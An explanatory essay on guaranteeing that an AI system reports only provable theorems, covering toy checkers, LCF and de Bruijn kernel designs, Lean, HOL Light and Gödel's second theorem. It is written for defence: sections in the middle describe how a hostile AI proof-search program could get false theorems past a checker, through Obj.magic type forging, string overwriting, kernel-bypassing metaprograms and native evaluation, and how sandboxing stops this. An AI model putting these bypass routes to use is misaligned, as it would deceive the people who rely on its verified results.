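# Proving that an AI system reports only theorems that have proofs

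## What it means for a system to report only provable theorems

A formal proof is a mathematical argument in which every step follows an explicit rule, so a computer program can check all of it. For decades, people have used such programs mostly to check proofs written by other people. AI systems now write more mathematical arguments than mathematicians can read, and even the companies that build these systems largely don't understand how they find their arguments. Mathematicians can still rely on an argument that passes the check, because the program examines only the argument, and an argument that follows the rules is a proof no matter where it came from.

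On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from an internal model, with versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the collection held 722 preprints on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

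Suppose one of those preprints announces a theorem, and a reader wants to know whether a proof of it exists. The model's record is some evidence. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But his estimate is about the whole collection, so the reader learns very little from it about a particular theorem. A specialist could provide better evidence by reading the manuscript, but this would be slow for hundreds of papers at once. Alternatively, a program could check a formal version of the proof. Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results came with one, and OpenAI conceded that some of the others might be faulty. In August the company had released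 a smaller set, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the model formalized every argument in Lean.

### A toy proof system and its checker

A formal system has a precise language, axioms that a proof may use without argument, and rules of inference that produce new statements from earlier ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be a mechanical way to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A machine can therefore also decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a proof.

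A very small system is enough to show how this works. Its formulas contain letters such as p and q, which stand for statements, and an arrow, which means "if … then". It has two axioms, both of them patterns in which the capital letters stand for any formula at all:

- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Its only rule is modus ponens: from X and X → Y, infer Y. Here is a proof in three lines.

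| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → (q → p) | Axiom 1, with p for A and q for B |
| 2 | (p → (q → p)) → ((p → q) → (p → p)) | Axiom 2, with p for A, q for B and p for C |
| 3 | (p → q) → (p → p) | Modus ponens from lines 1 and 2 |

A checking program receives these lines with their reasons and checks them in order. For line 1, it takes the pattern A → (B → A), replaces A with p and B with q, and compares the result with line 1 symbol by symbol. It checks line 2 against Axiom 2 in the same way, and both lines match. For line 3, it confirms that lines 1 and 2 come earlier and that line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 3. The program then accepts line 3, (p → q) → (p → p), as a theorem. The procedure doesn't depend on what p and q stand for or why anyone would want the theorem.

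If we add a fourth line, p → p, with the reason "modus ponens from lines 1 and 3", the program rejects the proof. Line 3 yields p → p only together with p → q, and line 1 is a different formula. Yet p → p is a theorem of the system. If we replace q with q → p throughout the original three lines, line 3 becomes (p → (q → p)) → (p → p). The part before the main arrow is an instance of axiom 1, so modus ponens gives p → p. The program was right to reject the four-line proof, but that rejection didn't establish whether p → p is a theorem.

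*Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) defines theorems and proofs in general terms, using a verifying program V that halts on every input. A statement x is a theorem exactly when V accepts the pair (x, σ) for some string σ, and that string is a proof of x. The proof may be arbitrarily long, and V may need arbitrarily many steps to check it.

### Soundness, completeness and truth

Write T for a formal system, Th(T) for the set of statements provable in T, and R for the set of statements that some computer system reports as theorems. The computer system has *report soundness* when

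R ⊆ Th(T),

that is, when every statement it reports has a proof in T. The definition does not require that anybody has seen the proof.

Completeness is the reverse inclusion, Th(T) ⊆ R, which means that the system reports everything provable. Neither property is worth much alone, because a program that never prints anything has report soundness and a program that prints every formula in the language is complete. If a weak AI system supplies the candidates and a good checker screens them, the weakness reduces completeness but not report soundness, so the list of theorems will be short or dull but not wrong.

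A formula can also be true without being provable in the toy system. Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is true whether p and q are true or false, but the toy system has no proof of it. We can show this by giving each letter a value of 0, ½ or 1, and giving X → Y the value 1 when the value of X is no greater than that of Y, and the value of Y otherwise. Both axioms then always have the value 1, and applying modus ponens to formulas with the value 1 gives only formulas with the value 1, so every theorem of the toy system has the value 1 whatever values the letters have. Peirce's law has the value ½ when p is ½ and q is 0, so it is not a theorem.

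A theorem of T can also be false, because T may have bad axioms. Adding the pattern A → B to the toy system as a third axiom makes every formula provable, since any theorem X together with X → Y gives Y. A program that reports arbitrary formulas would then satisfy R ⊆ Th(T). Report soundness is therefore only as valuable as T, and Gödel's theorems limit what anyone can prove about T's consistency. (When logicians call a formal system sound, they usually mean that everything provable in it is true, which is a property of T, while report soundness is a property of the program.) The same dependence arises in practice. The Lean reference manual lists three standard axioms that a theorem may rest on, and warns that a theorem resting on any other is valid only relative to that axiom.

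Report soundness also doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended. The Lean manual tells users to distinguish between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem states. Several days after OpenAI's October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

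If a system doesn't report a statement, that is no evidence that the statement is unprovable. A program could, in principle, generate every finite string in order of length, run the checker on each one, and print the last line of every proof that passes. Every theorem of T would eventually appear. A statement without a proof would never appear, but an observer could never distinguish it from a theorem whose shortest proof was still to come. Logicians call a set *decidable* if a mechanical method can settle whether any given item belongs to it, and *recursively enumerable* if a mechanical method can list its members. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some sets are enumerable but not decidable, and the key example is the set of statements provable in a consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Some weaker systems are decidable, such as arithmetic with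 addition but no multiplication. A program for that system could answer yes or no for every statement, so the absence of a "yes" could show that a statement has no proof.

Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, of which the release covered 372. Each of the remaining 3,600 or so may have a proof, a refutation, or neither. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures. That list would help readers judge the model, but it would not show that any of the problems lacks a solution. To learn that S is unprovable, a reader needs a positive report. If T is consistent, a proof of "not S" is enough.

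For a program that reports theorems, "computational soundness" would naturally mean report soundness, but cryptographers use the phrase to mean security against provers with limited computing power. Micali's computationally sound proofs are short strings that serve as evidence for a statement. He guarantees that a false statement, meaning one that can't be derived in a given theory, either has no such string or has only strings that are practically impossible to find. This is weaker than the guarantee in the toy system, where no amount of computing will find a proof of the bare formula p because none exists. Under Micali's definition, an acceptable string for an underivable statement might exist but be practically impossible to find. Cryptographers accept the weaker guarantee because it allows proofs that are much quicker to check than ordinary ones.

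### Why the guarantee belongs to a filter

An AI system is a program, and no test can determine for every program whether it announces only provable statements. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given property of behavior, unless every program has the property or none does. This result applies to report soundness, because a program that prints nothing has that property and a program that announces p as a theorem of the toy system lacks it.

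No program can test every system for report soundness. Suppose one could. For any program M and input i, we could write a new program that runs M on i without printing anything, then announces the unprovable statement p. If M runs forever on i, the new program announces nothing, so it is sound. If M stops, the new program announces p, so it is unsound. We could therefore use the test to determine whether M stops on i. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed that no program solves it for every M and i.

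Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving a *particular* program sound, and people do this for programs they write with the proof in mind. A large trained neural network is a poor candidate, since its behavior comes from billions of numbers that no person chose. Designers therefore put the guarantee in a separate filter. The AI system proposes a statement s and a candidate proof σ, and the filter runs the checker on the pair, publishing s if the checker accepts and nothing otherwise. If the checker accepts only real proofs, then R ⊆ Th(T), even if the AI is incompetent, guesses at random, or tries to deceive.

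That description assumes that the AI can publish only through the filter, and that the statement the filter publishes is the one the checker examined. Lean's manual classifies AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as "malicious", along with code that tries to exploit bugs or compromise the system. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment from which hostile code should be unable to escape, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that decides what counts as a theorem, and confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses comparator to verify submitted solutions automatically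 before they appear.

A filter makes a system's reports less complete because it holds back correct results that have not been fully formalized. If OpenAI had filtered its October results, it could have announced only the roughly 42% with a full formalization. It would have had to hold back the rest, most of which Sutherland estimates are correct or repairable.

### Checking each proof, or proving the whole system sound

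Someone who relies on a filter can ask for either of two kinds of certificate. With the first kind, every reported statement s has a stored proof σ, and the checker accepts the pair (s, σ). OpenAI's ten results of August came with certificates of this kind. Anyone who has σ can rerun the check or use a different checker. Each certificate covers a single theorem, so it does not guarantee that the system's future reports will have proofs.

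The other certificate is a proof that the system can never report a statement outside Th(T). It covers every future report, including those whose proofs nobody keeps. For the toy checker, the proof is a short induction. The program accepts line 1 of a list only if it is an axiom, because modus ponens needs earlier lines to cite, and axioms are theorems. If all the accepted lines up to some point are theorems, the next accepted line is either an axiom or follows from two of those theorems by modus ponens, so it is a theorem too. The last line of any accepted list therefore belongs to Th(T).

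That argument concerns the procedure as described in words, and a program that somebody actually writes may depart from it. Imagine that the programmer forgot one comparison, the one which confirms that the lines cited for modus ponens come earlier in the list. Let X be any instance of Axiom 1, and consider this submission:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | Modus ponens from lines 2 and 3 |
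| 2 | X | Axiom 1 |
| 3 | X → q | Modus ponens from lines 1 and 4 |
| 4 | q → (X → q) | Axiom 1 |

Each step has the right shape, and the faulty program accepts all four lines. But lines 1 and 3 depend on each other, and q could be any formula. Running the same program on the list again would repeat the mistake. An independently written checker would probably catch it. So would an attempt to prove the faulty program sound, because the argument breaks down at line 1, which the program allows to cite lines not yet shown to be theorems.

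## How proof assistants confine trust to a small kernel

A single missing comparison broke the toy checker, even though it was short enough to explain in a paragraph. Proof assistants, the programs in which people and AI systems write and check formal proofs, are far larger. They contain parsers, libraries and elaborate search procedures, too much code to expect it all to be free of mistakes. Their designers therefore try to ensure that only mistakes in a small part of the program, the kernel, can make it accept a false theorem. Most of today's systems follow one of two designs, both about fifty years old.

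### The LCF design: theorems as a protected type

In 1972 Robin Milner and his colleagues built a proof checker at Stanford for a logic of computable functions, or LCF. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, the checker stored every proof in memory, which limited the size of proofs, and users couldn't easily add to its fixed set of proof commands. The laboratory's computer could address little more than a megabyte of memory, and dozens of researchers shared it, as Paulson recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022).

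For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. But if the system keeps only the theorem, something else has to guarantee that there was a proof. Milner designed a programming language, ML, whose type system would provide that guarantee. A type is a category of values, such as whole numbers or text, and ML rejects a program that supplies a value of one type where another is needed. ML also has *abstract types*, whose values other code can create only through a fixed set of functions. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type, with the inference rules as its functions.

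For the toy system, the interface might look like this in OCaml, a modern dialect of ML:

```
type thm
val ax1   : formula -> formula -> thm
val ax2   : formula -> formula -> formula -> thm
val mp    : thm -> thm -> thm
val concl : thm -> formula
```

The first line declares a type `thm`, for theorem, and hides how the program stores its values. Given formulas A and B, `ax1` returns the theorem A → (B → A), and `ax2` does the same for the second axiom. The function `mp` takes two theorems and checks that the first has the form X → Y and that the second is X. If so, it returns the theorem Y; otherwise it stops with an error. Other code can use `concl` to read the formula that a theorem states, but no function turns a formula into a theorem that states it. Anyone who wants p → p as a theorem has to derive it. In the following lines, `imp` builds a formula with an arrow.

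```
let t1 = ax1 p (imp p p)
let t2 = ax2 p (imp p p) p
let t3 = mp t2 t1
let t4 = ax1 p p
let t5 = mp t3 t4
```

| Value | Theorem |
|---|---|
| t1 | p → ((p → p) → p) |
| t2 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) |
| t3 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) |
| t4 | p → (p → p) |
| t5 | p → p |

The system can now discard t1 to t4, because t5's type, `thm`, is enough to show that t5 was derived. The preface to the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF, which Paulson quotes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (2012), makes the general claim that "all values of type thm must be theorems".

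The circular proof that fooled the faulty toy checker can't arise here, because `mp` needs theorems that already exist. A programmer could still make other mistakes inside the kernel. For example, if `mp` failed to check that its second input was X, anyone could derive any statement.

Users can extend the system without changing the kernel. If we wrap the five lines above in a function that takes any formula A in place of p, we get a new rule that returns A → A. The function has no special privileges, and if it contains a mistake, one of its calls to `mp` will probably fail.

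People often prefer to work backwards from the goal, so Milner's group invented *tactics* to support this. A tactic takes a goal and returns simpler subgoals, along with a function that is supposed to turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. *Computational Logic* (2017) explains that a wrong tactic can't compromise soundness because subgoals are only statements to work on, and the function can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel.

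### HOL Light's kernel

HOL Light, which John Harrison wrote in OCaml, is an unusually clean example of this design. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* reports that the kernel is about 400 lines long. HOL Light uses higher-order logic, in which statements can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Engineers at Intel used HOL Light to verify floating-point algorithms, and mathematicians used it in the Flyspeck project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres.

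A HOL Light theorem has the form Γ ⊢ p, which means that p follows from the assumptions in the set Γ. Harrison's *HOL Light* lists ten primitive rules for deriving theorems. The notation λx. t stands for the function that takes x and returns t.

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | any term t | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ u = v | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s(u) = t(v) |
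| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| BETA | any term t | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | any formula p | {p} ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p ⇔ q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p ⇔ q |
| INST | Γ ⊢ p | the same theorem with terms in place of variables |
| INST_TYPE | Γ ⊢ p | the same theorem with types in place of type variables |

A few rules have side conditions. ABS, for instance, applies only if x doesn't occur free in the assumptions. The rules don't contain "and", "or" or "for all", because HOL Light defines these from equality. "P holds for all x" means that P equals the function that returns "true" for every x. HOL Light also has three axioms (extensionality, choice and the existence of an infinite type) and two principles, one for introducing new constants and one for introducing new types.

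Writing real proofs with these rules alone would be tedious, so HOL Light has a large body of code on top of the kernel. One function, `REAL_ARITH`, can prove, for example, that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. Harrison describes it as several dozen pages of code. If that code has a bug, he says, the function will either stop with an error or possibly return a true theorem other than the one requested, which the user can catch by comparing the result with the request. The bug can't produce a false theorem, because the code can construct theorems only through the kernel's ten rules.

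### The de Bruijn design: proofs as data

The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started Automath in the late 1960s. *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 2001) classes it with the early batch-oriented checkers, which processed a complete proof in one run. The design named after de Bruijn stores the whole formal proof so that a separate program can check it later. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk (quoted by Paulson) say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small program can check its proofs independently. The checker can be small even when the proof is several megabytes long, because it only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few rules.

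Paulson distinguishes the tactic script that a person writes from the proof object, the low-level construction in the rules of the logic. The checker does not use the script. A reader who distrusts everybody involved in finding the proof can write their own checker and run it on the proof object. They then need to trust only their own program and the logic.

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean both work this way, and in both the checker is a type checker. This relies on a correspondence between statements and types. We can think of a proof of p → q as a method for turning any proof of p into a proof of q, in other words as a function. We then treat each statement as a type, and the proofs of the statement as the values of that type. A proof of p → p is a function that takes a proof of p and returns one, and the simplest such function hands back its input:

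```
fun (h : p) => h
```

Axiom 1 of the toy system, p → (q → p), also has a simple proof, `fun (a : p) (b : q) => a`, which takes two proofs and returns the first. Modus ponens is applying a function to an input. A proof that something holds for every number x is a function that takes x and returns a proof for that x.

To check a proof, the program works out the term's type from its parts and compares it with the statement. In the example, h has type p, so the function that takes h and returns it has type p → p. If somebody offers the same function as a proof of p → q, the checker rejects it because its type is still p → p. The checker may also evaluate expressions in the types before comparing them. Because 2 + 2 evaluates to 4, it can accept a proof of 4 = 4 as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. Logicians call expressions such as 2 + 2 and 4 *definitionally equal*.

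### A Lean theorem from script to environment

Here is a small theorem in Lean. `Prop` is Lean's type of statements, and ∧ means "and".

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

After Lean has parsed the text, a component called the *elaborator* translates it into complete formal terms. The statement becomes ∀ p q, p ∧ q → q ∧ p. For the proof, the elaborator starts with a hole and runs the tactics to fill it. The tactic `constructor` fills the hole with `And.intro`, a function that combines a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of their conjunction. This leaves two smaller holes, one for a proof of q and one for a proof of p. The `exact` lines fill them with the right and left halves of h. The finished proof term, apart from some arguments that Lean doesn't normally display, is:

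```
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The elaborator then passes the name, the statement and the term to the kernel through `addDecl`. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one kernel function that infers the type of a term, another that simplifies terms by calculation, and a third that tests whether two terms are definitionally equal. The elaborator allows holes in terms, but the kernel does not. The kernel infers that `And.right h` has type q and `And.left h` has type p, so the application of `And.intro` has type q ∧ p, and the whole function has type ∀ p q, p ∧ q → q ∧ p. This type matches the statement, so the kernel adds `swap` to the *environment*, a table of everything accepted so far, indexed by name. Later proofs can cite `swap`. Lean also saves the term in a file when it compiles the module, so the proof is still available after the run ends.

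Suppose a bug in a tactic had filled the first hole with h. The kernel would reject the resulting term because its type would be p ∧ q → p ∧ q, which is a different statement. This check does not depend on how sophisticated the tactic is. `grind`, a recent and much more powerful tactic, uses methods from automatic theorem provers, but according to a Lean talk from June 2026 it produces ordinary proof terms that the kernel can check. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which uses Lean, states that users needn't trust any automation, since the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces.

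Modern systems mix the two designs to some extent. As *Pure Type Systems without Explicit Contexts* (2010) explains, an abstract type of theorems suits Rocq's kind of logic badly, so Rocq's kernel protects the environment instead. Code outside the kernel can build any raw term, but it can extend the environment only through the kernel.

### Comparing the two designs

Milner discarded proofs to save memory, and memory is still a consideration. Paulson, who developed the LCF-style system Isabelle, writes that proofs have grown as fast as computers and that it is still easy to run out of memory. He says he needs the 32 gigabytes on his own machine for running several search programs at once, rather than for proof objects, which Isabelle doesn't store. He notes that Rocq users have many tricks for making their proof objects smaller.

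It is less clear which approach is faster. An LCF system checks each step as it performs it, so nothing is left to check at the end. A de Bruijn system has to build a term and then check it, though its tactics can search freely without calling the kernel. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) says that the LCF approach makes proof procedures harder to implement, in exchange for less code to trust. Carneiro measured how long a later check takes in Lean, using Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, which hundreds of people wrote over several years. Lean's own kernel needed only about 45 minutes, on a single thread of a laptop processor, to check the stored proofs of Mathlib and everything it depends on.

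The two designs differ most in how a sceptic can check a theorem afterwards. An unmodified LCF system produces no certificate. A sceptic can rerun the original scripts, but this requires all the tactics as well as the kernel, and it relies on the same kernel again. With a stored proof object, a sceptic can use a different checker and ignore the scripts. For an AI system that reports only the names of its theorems, the LCF design would be enough to guarantee report soundness, but outsiders would have no proofs to examine.

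Harrison says that an LCF system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion in a sense, except that the proof exists only briefly and the kernel checks it as it is created. The kernel can also record each rule as it applies it, which produces a proof object. *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library* describes doing this with HOL Light and extracting the core of its library in a standard format. Whoever runs the system has to decide in advance to record the proofs, and then has to store them.

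Metamath, which Norman Megill began in the 1990s, takes the de Bruijn idea much further. Its checker has almost no logic built in. Even modus ponens is an entry in a database of axioms, and the checker's main job is to substitute formulas for variables. A Metamath proof is a list of labels, which the checker processes in order using a stack. When it reaches the label of an axiom or an earlier theorem, it takes the inputs off the stack, substitutes them into the statement, and puts the result back. At the end, the stack must hold only the theorem. A complete checker fits into a few hundred lines of code, and people have written many in different languages.

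In return, the proofs are long. The derivation of p → p in the table above uses Axiom 1 twice, Axiom 2 once and modus ponens twice. Written out in full for Metamath, it takes 40 labels, 35 of which only assemble formulas on the stack so that the checker can substitute them. A compressed format avoids building the same formula twice. Metamath's checker also doesn't calculate, so a proof must spell out the steps behind a numerical fact that Lean's kernel could settle by evaluation. This trade is reasonable when a computer writes the proofs and storage is cheap, but it becomes harder to sustain for proofs that involve heavy computation.

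### Why a hostile search program does no harm

In both designs, the induction from the toy checker extends to any search program that can create theorems only by calling the kernel. Each call either returns an axiom or applies a valid rule to existing theorems, so everything the program creates is provable in the formal system, even if the program is an AI that is trying to publish a false result.

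This strong conclusion needs several premises. The most obvious is that the kernel's code implements the rules correctly, which is why the kernel is kept small.

An LCF system also needs its programming language to enforce types without exception. *QED at Large* (2020) observes that the design reduces the soundness of the logic to the soundness of the host language's type system. *Design and Implementation of the Andromeda Proof Assistant* (2018) says that Andromeda relies on OCaml's type system to stop untrusted code from forging values. But OCaml has a function, `Obj.magic`, which tells the compiler to treat a value as belonging to any type. A hostile program could use it to pass off anything as a theorem. Older versions of OCaml also allowed programs to change a piece of text in place. HOL Light represents each logical constant by its name, with T for "true" and F for "false". A program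 that could overwrite the text inside the theorem ⊢ T could turn it into ⊢ F, a proof of False, without breaking any type rule. The HOL Light installation notes therefore prefer the OCaml option that makes text unchangeable. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's developers, gives the original LCF the top rating on this point in a comparison of related systems, because its version of ML had neither changeable text nor holes in the type system.

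There must also be no way to bypass the kernel. A discussion among Isabelle users, to which Schmalz contributed, lists several possible weaknesses, such as a feature that loads theorems from disk as statements without proofs, or a way to overwrite the list of axioms. Lean lets users write programs that manipulate Lean itself, and Carneiro notes that such a program can add a theorem to the environment without any check. Because Lean stores proofs, a tool called lean4checker can catch this by sending them through the kernel again.

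For AI-written proofs, a good reason to prefer the de Bruijn design is that it can keep a hostile search program away from the checker. In an LCF system, the search program usually runs in the same process as the kernel, and only the type system separates them. A de Bruijn system can save the proof as a file and check it on another machine. Comparator, the Lean tool for high-risk cases, exports the proof from a sandbox and replays it outside. The checker still has to read a file that an adversary wrote, but this gives the adversary much less opportunity to attack than running its code would.

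Users must also trust the compiler that translated the kernel, the operating system and the hardware. Harrison concedes that he has no fully satisfactory answer for a sceptic who doubts these. Some researchers have since extended their proofs about HOL Light's logic down to machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

Finally, the axioms and the rules for definitions have to be sound, because the kernel will apply a bad rule just as it applies a good one. Gordon reports that the first rules for definitions in HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light, seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition could introduce a contradiction. The repair was simple, but programming the original rules more carefully would not have prevented the problem.

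### What native evaluation adds

Some proofs consist mostly of computation. Suppose a theorem follows if none of ten million cases is a counterexample. A Lean user can write a program `check` that tests each case, prove that the theorem holds if `check` returns true, and then show that it does return true. The kernel can establish this last step by evaluating `check` step by step according to the rules of the logic, but kernels do this much more slowly than compiled code would.

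Lean offers native evaluation. Carneiro explains that when the kernel encounters a special function called `reduceBool`, Lean compiles the program in question to bytecode, runs it, and accepts the result. No proof object records the steps, so a user who relies on this must trust Lean's compiler and bytecode interpreter as well as the kernel.

Native evaluation can make Lean inconsistent even if the compiler has no bugs. Lean's `implemented_by` annotation lets programmers attach a faster implementation to a definition, but Lean doesn't check that the two agree. Suppose a user defines c as false and attaches code that returns true. The kernel can then prove that c is false by ordinary evaluation and accept that c is true by native evaluation, which together give a proof of False. Compiled programs can also call C functions, which Lean's logic doesn't describe. Carneiro calls native evaluation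 "unsound by design" and left it out of his own checker. He adds that this is a minor limitation, because Mathlib and many other projects avoid the feature.

Native evaluation has legitimate uses, such as checking the output of a large search, and a programmer may have good reasons to trust the compiler for a particular result. But in a filter for AI-written proofs, it lets the adversary supply code whose output the checker accepts. Lean shows this dependence when a user asks which axioms a theorem rests on, so a filter can refuse any theorem that uses native evaluation. Rocq has a similar feature, `native_compute`, which uses OCaml's compiler to speed up evaluation and so raises the same question of whether to trust the compiler.

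### Why kernels grow

Users want faster checking, and the easiest way to provide it is often to move something into the kernel, which works against keeping the kernel small. Even HOL Light's ten rules include one that isn't strictly needed. Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, points out that TRANS follows from the others. To get s = u from s = t and t = u, we can apply REFL to the function "s equals …", use MK_COMB with t = u to obtain (s = t) ⇔ (s = u), and then use EQ_MP with s = t to get s = u. Without TRANS, the kernel would have one rule fewer, but proofs use TRANS constantly, and each use would become three steps.

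Lean's designers chose the name partly because they wanted a leaner kernel than Rocq's, whose many interacting features had led to periodic reports of unsoundness. But when they rewrote the system as Lean 4, they extended the kernel to improve performance. Carneiro describes three additions.

In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so one million is zero with the successor operation applied a million times. Adding or multiplying large numbers in this form is impractically slow. Lean 4's kernel therefore stores numbers in the usual compact form and has fast built-in versions of 15 functions, including addition, multiplication and division. It has to assume that the fast addition agrees with the one defined in the logic. Carneiro's checker tests this when it loads the definition of addition, by confirming that a + 0 equals a and that a +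 (n + 1) equals (a + n) + 1. The original kernel doesn't run this test, which he considers technically unsound, although an attacker would need to replace Lean's basic library to exploit it.

The second addition concerned *inductive types*, such as the natural numbers, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. In a *nested* inductive type, the new type appears inside another one, as when we define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones outside the kernel, so the kernel only had to check the simpler types. This was slow, so the Lean 4 kernel does much of the translation itself, checks the result, and then translates back.

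The third was a primitive operation for extracting a component from a structure, such as the left half of a pair. Lean 3 did this through the general rule for taking apart values of an inductive type, which produced bulky terms. Lean 4 also added a rule that any structure is definitionally equal to the one rebuilt from its components, so the equality test has to check for this case too.

The equality test was already the most delicate part of the kernel. Carneiro calls its worst-case running time "galactically large" but says that clever shortcuts keep it usable on the proofs that people actually write. Evaluation in Lean's logic can run forever, so the kernel needs timeouts and depth limits. If a shortcut misses a real equality, or the kernel stops too early, Lean rejects a good proof. A shortcut that equates two different terms is more serious, because the kernel can then accept a proof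 of a false statement.

Moving a feature out of the kernel has drawbacks too, since the same work then requires longer proof terms and slower checks, as it does in Metamath. Lean's history suggests that adding features to the kernel does risk introducing soundness bugs, though one system's record isn't enough to estimate the size of that risk. Carneiro knows of no soundness bug reported in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history, but several were found after the kernel was extended for Lean 4.

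## What logic allows anyone to prove about a proof checker

Lean's developers can fix every kernel bug that people report and still not know whether others remain. A mathematical proof about the kernel could settle the question, but it is important to be clear about what such a proof would establish. People often run together three claims about a checking program and its formal system T:

- *Correctness*: if the program accepts a proof of a statement, T proves the statement.
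- *Consistency*: T doesn't prove False.
- *Truth*: every statement that T proves is true of the things its users have in mind, such as the whole numbers.

When Carneiro announced his own Lean checker in 2023, he distinguished two theorems he would like to have. One is that everything the kernel accepts is a theorem of Lean's type theory. The other is that this type theory has a model in set theory, so it doesn't prove False. He said he was more worried about the first, because a big program leaves a lot of room for trivial errors.

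### Correctness is a claim about a program

The proof by induction that the toy checker is correct needed very little mathematics. To formalize it, we can code formulas and lists of formulas as numbers, so that the checker becomes a function on numbers. We then prove by induction on k that the first k lines of any accepted list form a proof. A computer can test this for any particular list and k, and a very weak theory is enough for induction on statements of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a theory, primitive recursive arithmetic, which has induction only for statements without quantifiers. This theory suffices for the general theory of formal syntax, and logicians often treat it as an unproblematic background for studying more controversial systems.

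A correctness proof for Lean's kernel would be far longer and would have to handle evaluations that may never end, which Carneiro's checker cuts off after a fixed number of steps. But it would still be about what a program does with finite strings. It wouldn't have to justify Lean's axioms, just as a checker for the toy system can be correct even when the system includes the disastrous extra axiom A → B.

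### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency if it has mechanically recognizable axioms and enough arithmetic to formalize reasoning about its own proofs.

Write ⊥ for False and □A for the arithmetical sentence which expresses that A has a proof in T. Then ¬□⊥ expresses that T is consistent. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives the theorem from three conditions:

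- P1: If T proves A, then T proves □A. Given an actual proof of A, T can follow a checker's run on it step by step.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). We can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A and add one line by modus ponens.
- P3: T proves □A → □□A. This is P1 carried out inside T. For Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, the argument takes about a dozen tedious pages.

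Gödel also found a way to construct a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G, so that G in effect states its own unprovability. T then proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G → (□G → ⊥) | Construction of G |
| 2 | □(G → (□G → ⊥)) | P1 |
| 3 | □G → (□□G → □⊥) | P2, used twice |
| 4 | □G → □□G | P3 |
| 5 | □G → □⊥ | Lines 3 and 4 |

Suppose T also proves ¬□⊥. By line 5, T proves ¬□G, which is equivalent to G. So T proves G, and by P1 it proves □G. T proves both □G and ¬□G, so it is inconsistent.

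A theory's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The greater loss is that a weaker theory can't prove the stronger one consistent either. Mathematicians can formalize most of mathematics in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. David Hilbert hoped to prove such theories consistent in a much weaker theory of finite symbol strings. But ZFC includes that weaker theory under a suitable translation, so if the weaker theory proved ZFC consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency.

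The theorem doesn't apply to the toy system, which contains no arithmetic. The table of values 0, ½ and 1 from the first section proves the toy system consistent, because every theorem always has the value 1 and the bare formula p doesn't. The theorem still allows convincing arguments for the consistency of a strong theory, but they must use something that the theory can't prove.

### A checker that never accepts False

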